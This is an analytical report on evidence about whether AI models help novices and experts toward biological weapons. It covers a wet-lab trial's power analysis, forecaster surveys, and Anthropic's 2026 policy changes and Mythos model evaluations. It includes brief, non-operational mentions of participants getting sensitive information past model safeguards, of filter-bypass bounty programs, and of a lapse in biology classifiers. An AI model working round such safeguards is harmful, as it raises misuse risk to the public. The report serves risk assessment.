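For a result to count as significant in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the gap between the groups has to exceed about 1.64 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of seeing such a gap, the true difference has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.49 in total. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the true success rates and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the gap is

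√( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* ).

With *p*₀ at 6.6%, the control group's rate, and *n* at 76, the condition holds when *p*₁ is about 20%. The standard error is then 5.4 percentage points, and 2.49 times this is about 13.4 points, the gap between 6.6% and 20%. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was therefore roughly a threefold rise. Hong and colleagues used a somewhat stricter exact test, for which *p*₁ would have to be about 22%. For the difference to be significant, at least 13 of the 77 participants with models would have had to finish, compared with the five who finished without them.

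Much smaller effects could also matter. By the same calculation, a trial would need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%. To detect a 1.42-fold rise, it would need nearly 1,200 per group, about 15 times as many participants as Active Site had.

The trial was less sensitive than the researchers had planned. Using pilot simulations, they expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. The shortfall came from two tasks. They expected 58.5% of the control group to succeed at cloning, but only 18% did, and they expected 42% to succeed at virus production, but only 12% did. In cell culture, the control group's success rate was almost exactly the 53% they had assumed, although the paper elsewhere describes the group's performance as much better than anticipated.

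The null result is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, such as the models of mid-2025 having already turned ordinary students into competent virologists. By a rough calculation, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true completion rate of between 2% and 13%. It is therefore very unlikely that even one in five novices using those models would complete these tasks in eight weeks.

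The trial is much weaker evidence against smaller amounts of help that might still worry a developer. If a thousand people with bad intentions had the same laboratory and eight weeks, a rise from 6.6% to 10% would mean 34 more successes, but the trial would probably not have detected a rise that small. A company whose policy requires it to show that its model is far enough below a threshold can use this result only if it has decided that increases of this size are acceptable.

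The trial also left out work that a real attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, simplified the cloning task, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. An attacker's virus would probably be harder to make, too. But an attacker could work for longer than 156 hours and might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

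### Why 2.62 cannot be compared with Anthropic's 2.8

It is tempting to conclude from the upper limit of 2.62 that the laboratory trial put the models of that period just under the 2.8× line that Anthropic had used for its written-plan trial. (The number appears twice by coincidence, as the upper limit for the core tasks and as the upper limit of the pooled estimate.)

Anthropic's figure is a ratio of average marks, which give credit for a partly correct plan, whereas Active Site's is a ratio of completion rates, and its main outcome gives no partial credit. A participant who succeeded at cell culture and cloning but failed at virus production counts as a failure, though a marker might have given them two-thirds of the marks. If a model helps many people complete two tasks instead of one, the average mark will rise a good deal while the completion rate doesn't change.

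The pooled estimate concerns a single task, while a weapon requires success at many. This makes it an imperfect match for Anthropic's figure, although Anthropic originally derived that figure with a real-world trial in mind, which a laboratory result may resemble more closely than a written plan does. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make the whole sequence 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely to succeed. This example shows only that a limit on the ratio for one task isn't a limit on the ratio for a complete attack. The gains didn't appear to multiply this way in the trial, where the group with models did slightly worse on the sequence as a whole and the tasks were far from independent.

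To apply a threshold such as 2.8× to laboratory data, a developer would have to specify which tasks it covers, what counts as success, and how likely success is without a model. That likelihood matters because tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds much less risk than tripling a one-in-15 chance.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% for the control group and 27% for the group with models.

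Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, which suggests that people who do this work every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. But the virologists' figures imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is nearer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

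Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, after seeing the trial's result, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

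This change is modest, and it is hard to tell how much of it the trial caused, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then. Respondents differed from one another by much more. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Two people starting from those estimates could agree about everything in the trial and still want very different safeguards.

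Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The respondents evidently think that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, and that many outbreaks wouldn't involve a novice with a chatbot. An increase of 0.4 percentage points is still large for an event of this size. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would add 400 expected deaths in a single year.

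The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold effect soon. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

### Wrong advice as well as inexperience

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It casts doubt on whether the null result confirms that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, as many readers concluded. Their reasoning was that a model can explain a procedure but can't give anyone practical skill. The paper concentrates on the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set before doing any practical work.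 A capable model should be able to solve this problem, because it involves reading sequences.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked which fragments people with models had used in their final attempts. Only 33 had the right ones, and four of those had chosen an unsuitable method for joining them, which left 29 people who could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong fragments and then used those in the laboratory.

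Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate in the original count. The true figure for novices with good advice may be lower, because participants who chose correctly despite the models' mistakes were probably more able or more careful than the rest, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Still, about half of the 60 people who requested materials had a plan that couldn't work, however skilled they were.

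Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer that a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible for cloning, where the control group had little success and models gave poor advice. But the analysis doesn't show that the main outcome would change much, because it didn't repeat the laboratory work with a newer model. The null result still gives developers less reassurance than it did, because part of that reassurance came from model errors they were bound to try to fix.

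The week before, SecureBio published *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts therefore risk relying too much on inexperience to prevent it. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the control group learned cell culture without a teacher or AI. But more than four-fifths of each group failed at cloning and at virus production, and about 94% of all participants failed to complete the full sequence.

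### The computer-based study and smaller laboratory trials

Other laboratory evidence is more limited. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a task with harmless bacteria, some with an OpenAI model and some with only the internet. The pilot also found no significant difference between the groups, but it was very unlikely to find one with only ten people. Hong and colleagues also cite laboratory work by the UK AI Security Institute, which they count among studies that were small, short or both.

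The strongest evidence on the other side is a computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio. Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

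The study's interval is much narrower than Active Site's because it collected a large number of answers, not because it had more participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the long computational tasks, usually one each. The study is therefore better evidence of how models affect performance across many questions than of how different kinds of people would perform with them.

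Long-form virology was the one notable exception to the gains, as novices with models did no better than those without. The test appears to be a version of one on which Claude Opus 4, working alone, had passed Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 capability on one of two tasks. If novices gain nothing from models on such a test, a high score for a model alone is poor evidence of uplift. But the set-up may have hidden a benefit. The researchers gave every participant the paper on which the task was based, so the control group started with the most important source, while the models had to find it themselves. The task's length is unlikely to explain the result, since Scale AI reports that the gaps were generally largest on longer and more complex tasks.

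The two studies probably disagree mainly because they asked novices to do different things. At a computer, a novice can often get the whole answer from a model and submit it without understanding it. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model and judge its advice, and one uncorrected mistake could ruin an experiment. The control groups also differed. Several of the computer-based tests used questions whose answers are hard to find online, whereas people in the laboratory had eight weeks to learn from other sources, and both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Small amounts of help are also detectable in an average over many answers, but usually not in pass-or-fail results on three difficult tasks.

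## Anthropic, February 2026: a policy rewritten after ambiguous results

On 24 February 2026, six days after Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and published a risk assessment covering all its models. The trial had found no significant benefit from AI models, but Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and explained why it didn't expect such evidence to settle the matter.

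The null result didn't prompt the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also wrote that the results of a large randomised trial, apparently the one that produced the null result, were still forthcoming.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its original policy in 2023, it planned to add safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. It hoped to then use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. The plan depended on tests that could show when a model had crossed a threshold.

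When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models come out before such a study is finished.

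"Ambiguous" fairly describes a trial that found no difference in its main outcome but couldn't exclude a doubling of the success rate. The point about timing is also mostly right. A slow trial can rarely show that the latest models are harmless, because a null result for older models doesn't rule out that newer, more capable ones help novices. If the older models had clearly helped, though, the newer ones probably would too. However, the participants had access to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 without knowing whether the model needed those safeguards. The trial was therefore still relevant to that question, though it didn't measure the effect of Opus 4 separately.

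Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it admitted that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Karnofsky pointed out that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough that serious risk could still be prevented, but late enough that a campaign for global action could succeed.

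OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken their own precautions without proof of danger. But a company that doesn't want the burden of safeguards can reasonably ask for that proof, and Anthropic doesn't have it.

### Classification by comparison with Opus 4

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy, explains how the company now decides which safeguards a model needs. Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, which it judges from automated tests. It reserves the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier that might qualify for ASL-2.

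| Claude models, February 2026 | Versions under ASL-3 | Versions under ASL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus (the most capable) | 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 |
| Sonnet (cheaper and less capable) | 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 |
| Haiku (the fastest and least capable) | None | 3.5 and 4.5 |
| Older models weaker than Sonnet 4 | None | All |

Under this rule, Anthropic does not have to decide whether each new model has crossed the threshold. It only has to determine whether the model is at least as capable as Opus 4, which even saturated benchmarks can often show. The fixed reference point also protects against gradual drift.

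The drawback is that doubt about whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 extends to all later classifications. Anthropic had called its use of ASL-3 for that model provisional, and by February it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. But Opus 4 had become the standard for judging other models. If it never needed ASL-3, some of the stronger models may not need it either.

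The rule also refers to general capabilities, which may not match ability in biology. A model that improved only at programming would get safeguards it didn't need, which is a tolerable error for a precaution. Missing a model with weaker general abilities but unusually good biology skills would be worse, so Anthropic still needs to test its smaller models on biology.

The report's evidence comes from several models. Anthropic gave another model's result where it hadn't run a test on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4, or where the other model had scored higher. The table shows which model each result came from.

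| Test | Evidence for the ASL-3 group | Evidence for the ASL-2 group |
|---|---|---|
| Written-plan trial | 2.53× uplift (Opus 4) | 1.70× uplift (Sonnet 4) |
| Deloitte red-teaming | Substantially more risk in certain parts of the process (Opus 4) | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm (Sonnet 4) |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) |
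| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Above human level on all four (Opus 4.6) | Below human level on all four (Sonnet 4) |

Anthropic didn't repeat the written-plan trial or the Deloitte red-teaming for Opus 4.6, so both results are for Opus 4 and date from May 2025. The automated tests leave little doubt that Opus 4.6 is the stronger model. For example, it scored 0.912 on the second virology task, where Opus 4 scored 0.72. But the tests don't show how much more Opus 4.6 would help a novice.

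Haiku 4.5 is the hardest case. It scored 0.76 on the first virology task, closer to Opus 4's 0.83 than to Sonnet 4's 0.55. In 2025, Anthropic treated any score between 0.50 and 0.80 as a reason for more testing. The February table lists only 0.80, labeled as the ASL-3 threshold, so Haiku's score looks more reassuring than it would have in 2025.

Haiku 4.5 is also the kind of model Anthropic says it reserves uplift trials for, but the report includes no trial result for it. If Anthropic followed its own rule for filling in the table, it either ran no trial with Haiku 4.5 or found that participants did no better with it than with Sonnet 4, but it doesn't say which.

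### What uplift trials are now for

Anthropic has almost reversed the roles of benchmarks and trials. High scores on automated tests are now enough to place a model under ASL-3, while an uplift trial can help show that a weaker model doesn't need it.

This makes sense if a trial is meant to help Anthropic choose safeguards. A positive result for Opus 4.6 would keep it under ASL-3. A null result would probably be too imprecise, or arrive too late, for Anthropic to remove the safeguards. For a small model that customers choose for its speed and price, a trial could determine whether Anthropic runs the filters.

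But using trials this way makes their design more important. A null result from a small or badly run trial would suit a developer that wants to justify lighter safeguards. The developer should therefore have to show that even the largest effect compatible with the data would be acceptable. Sonnet 4's trial meets this standard only on the narrowest reading of Anthropic's margins of error.

Reserving trials for weaker models also has a drawback. Clear evidence that a frontier model helps novices wouldn't change Anthropic's own safeguards, but it would greatly strengthen the case for others to act. If Anthropic doesn't run trials on frontier models itself, it has to rely on outside studies like the Active Site trial for that evidence.

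### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic put its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". Neither of the report's two chapters on these weapons cites the Active Site trial, so readers can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave it. The omission is strange, because the announcement published the same day mentions an extensive wet-lab trial. The report also lists disagreement about tacit knowledge among the reasons test scores are hard to translate into real danger, and the trial was the largest public experiment on that question. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding bad news, since including a null result would, if anything, have made the models look safer.

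The verdict doesn't depend much on the trial anyway. As a rough approximation, the expected number of extra successful attacks is

*N* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *N* is the number of people who would try, *s* is the share of them who get sustained help from a model despite its safeguards, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their chances of success with and without that help. Uplift trials provide evidence about *p*₁ − *p*₀. Anthropic doesn't use this formula, but its argument for the ASL-2 models is in effect that *p*₁ − *p*₀ is small. For the ASL-3 models it is unsure about that difference and argues that *s* is small.

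Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert would probably need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get useful answers from a protected model, this person would need a way around the filters that worked for many questions and didn't make the answers much worse. Anthropic had known of no such method being publicly available since May 2025, even though it had offered up to $45,000 for each one reported and more than 100 outside researchers a month, on average, had been looking. It considered other routes, such as stealing the model, unlikely.

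Anthropic acknowledged several weaknesses in this argument:

- It had taken longer than it hoped to fix the weaknesses that researchers reported privately.
- It had given lower priority to the slower monitoring that was part of its 2025 safeguards, because it hadn't found the results useful enough.
- One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, and Anthropic didn't require filters for US government users with security clearances.
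- It had no confident view on whether someone could get enough help from a single session and then work alone.

Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it called this risk "very low" without giving a probability, so outsiders can't check that judgment against a number. Anthropic did write that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. By this standard, the Active Site trial could not have offered much reassurance.

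In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic, in a later Risk Report, had disclosed an 11-month gap in its biological classifiers, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors, and had downgraded the February verdict. If the gap was continuous, it must have included February, because Anthropic had first activated these classifiers less than 15 months earlier. Most of the exchanges probably had nothing to do with biology, and contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers. However, the February chapter on known weapons doesn't mention the gap, at least outside its redacted passages, even though its verdict relied on the classifiers.

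### From fixed levels to written arguments

Earlier versions of the policy linked each capability threshold to an AI Safety Level, which set out the safeguards a model at that threshold would need. In version 3.0, Anthropic uses these levels only for protections it already has. It considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to show that using or stealing a model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic thinks depend more on access to materials than on knowledge.

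Under the old policy, the choice of safeguards depended on what a model could do. The new argument is about the risk that remains after safeguards, so Anthropic can make it without settling what the model can do. Anthropic wrote in its February report that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons, and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient whether or not they do.

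Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons the two are close, since Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. They differ more at higher thresholds, where Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against state-backed attackers but doesn't promise to do so alone. Anthropic previously implied that it would pause development if it couldn't meet the required standard. Its announcement of the new version cites RAND's assessment that the most demanding level of security is "currently not possible".

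Karnofsky gave another reason for the change, which concerns how a company interprets its own tests. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next biological threshold. He expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

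ASL-3 probably created less of this pressure, because Anthropic could add the safeguards at a reasonable cost and continue to sell the model. OpenAI had faced a similar contrast between ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss. If the consequences of a finding affect how a company reads ambiguous evidence, the company is likely to be most cautious when caution disrupts its business least.

### Lost commitments and more discretion

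The most common criticism was that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions believing Anthropic would pause if the danger became too great. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

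The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They also fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding.

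Other criticism concerned the company's discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The policy requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research.

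The same two officers had made the final decision on Opus 4, and the policy had relied on a written case instead of preset tests since October 2024. The more important change for biology is that version 3.0 doesn't restate the old rule for uncertain cases, which required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic still follows this rule in practice and promises to report noteworthy departures from the practices described in its Risk Reports, but it can abandon a practice more easily than a written rule.

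Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on and set the pace. Karnofsky added that the company will find it easier to report high risks honestly if doing so doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they prefer openness about these limits to promises that a company won't keep. They note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, but complain that the company still largely assesses its own work. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign* reported that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the transparent risk reporting but worried that a more flexible policy could let danger grow too gradually to prompt a response.

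Anthropic has since answered some of these complaints. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Some evidence also suggests that it takes its non-binding goals seriously. One goal was to build an internal system that could find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged the result.

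The criticism is less serious for known biological weapons than for risks where Anthropic has no strong safeguards yet. Mowshowitz objected to the policy but accepted the February argument that the risk from known biological weapons was low. He cited the difficulty of getting around the filters, Anthropic's ability to monitor use, and the small number of people who want to cause this kind of harm. He wrote this months before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers.

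## Anthropic in 2026: the Mythos models and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its system cards call them CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. CB-1 is essentially the novice threshold that Opus 4 may or may not have crossed. By spring, Anthropic had little left to decide about CB-1, because every new frontier model was more capable than Opus 4 and so got the same ASL-3 safeguards. The difficult judgments were now about CB-2 and a new line of models called Mythos.

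Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for cyber defence, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From June, the company released each new model in two forms with identical weights. Mythos is for vetted users, while Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 |
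|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Not crossed; risk would stay low even with general release |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Not crossed, but near the border and "much less clear" than before |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not crossed |

### How the definition changed

As of April, a model crossed the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. But it meant the threshold to capture a much bigger change, like giving a team constant access to a world-leading expert. It judged Mythos Preview by that standard and said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match.

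It did so on 26 May. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording, under which a model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model for the whole job, from design to deployment, instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

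According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Under the new version, a model must therefore provide more help to cross the threshold, but the catastrophe can be smaller. The change in how much help is required matters more for Mythos 5, which came out 14 days later. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the old definition of CB-2, apart from the size of the catastrophe, but under the new definition Anthropic could conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

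Anthropic had announced its plan in April and was already using the narrower reading, so the timing is less convenient than it looks. And a threshold that almost any good research assistant crosses wouldn't be much use. But the change left a gap, because a model can now make an expert team considerably more likely to succeed without reaching any threshold above CB-1.

### Better protocols, but none that would work

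Anthropic ran two trials of Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. In the first, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make, though scientists had already published descriptions of how to produce it. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

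| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |

The control group, six biologists with only the internet, did significantly worse than the group with Mythos Preview, which was evidence that the model helped. But Anthropic would have considered the score notable only if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and even the best protocol had two.

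This threshold is better than the 2.8× ratio of 2025 because it doesn't depend on how well the control group does. It also has a practical meaning, since a protocol with four critical failures won't work even if it is much better than someone else's. An average can still hide whether anyone produced a protocol with no critical failures, which matters most, but nobody did in this trial.

The groups were too small for fine comparisons. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than those who had used the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours, or perhaps by chance.

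Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. If people with PhDs add so little to what the model writes, someone with less training might get a protocol of similar quality. That possibility is more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. The protocol would still fail, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out. The company doesn't list this trial among its tests of Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so outsiders can't tell whether later models got closer to 1.8.

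In the second trial, ten biologists using Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but reports no control group. Instead, external experts judged how much the model had helped and whether each plan would work. Even one plan would have been notable if it did well on both counts and was distinguishable from what earlier models had produced. No plan met that standard, and the graders thought the results were similar to those for earlier models.

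Anthropic changed the design of its biological planning trial for Mythos 5, using five teams that each had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. A parallel trial on novel chemical agents did have a control group of three chemists, compared with seven who had the model. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but three people are a weak basis for estimating its size. Anthropic doesn't list the biological planning trial among its tests for Mythos 5.1.

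### What the experts thought

More than a dozen specialists tried to develop attack scenarios with Mythos Preview and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no more help than a textbook or simple web search would offer, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

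Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it required a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The ratings were therefore consistent with both of Anthropic's conclusions about the model.

The specialists' scenarios were largely feasible, unlike those of the biologists in the planning trial. Anthropic inferred that the model multiplies expertise people already have but doesn't replace it. That is plausible, but the specialists rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, and Anthropic reports no scenarios from similar specialists working without the model, who might have done nearly as well.

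Experts were more impressed by Mythos 5. Chemists rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and some biologists said it gave integrated design help that "few people could provide on demand". For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic reported a median rating of 2 from the biologists, and those who had tested both models rated the new one the same or lower. Two chemists gave it a 3 and a third gave it a 0. With so few experts and so much disagreement, replacing one of them could noticeably change the result.

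### Generalists against specialists

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. This is close to what CB-2's definition describes, since people without the scarce expertise did as well as those who had it. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

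With six teams, the ranking means little, because generalists would take both top places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The exercise also had no teams working without the model. Specialists would presumably have done much better than generalists without it, but Anthropic didn't measure that gap, so it can't say how much the model narrowed it. Perhaps 16 hours is too short for a specialist's knowledge to show.

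Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario", and Anthropic agreed. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical problems that the model missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

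Together, the two rounds suggest that the model narrows the gap considerably on a written plant biology task. CB-2 requires much more, including checking that a design works and putting it into practice.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used different scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. According to the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The June estimate of 72.5 days was for a different task, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Mythos had become less useful. The top-rated report came from a team of specialists, and no report had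 ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These low scores suggest that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the CB-2 threshold, and they are better evidence than the participants' impressions, which suggest that it had.

### Automated tests that no longer track the judgment

Anthropic ran the same benchmarks for known weapons as in 2025, and newer tests for CB-2. In the RNA test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, a model has to predict how well RNA sequences will perform and design better ones. Dyno had given the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

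| Test | Anthropic's line | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 57.4% | 56% | 58% |
| DNA-order screening test | All 10 pathogens | None reliably | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | 75th percentile of people | Above on both | Above on both | Above on both |

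Scores on the first four tests fell or hardly changed between April and June. Over the same period, Anthropic decided that its models had made significant gains and that its judgment on CB-2 had become much harder to make.

In 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first virology task, which was below the line. Anthropic explained that the model's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and it didn't treat the result as a real decline. This is sensible, but it means the line can no longer be used to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold. The low score didn't suggest that Mythos 5 was below its threshold, and a score of 0.83 on the same kind of task in 2025 had not been enough to show that Opus 4 had crossed its own.

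The DNA-order test has other problems. Anthropic doubts that the test's scores indicate much about whether a design would be biologically viable, and plans to drop the test. The threshold for "high concern" also changed. In June, a model would have reached it by getting past every screening method for one pathogen, but in September it had to meet all the test's criteria for all ten pathogens.

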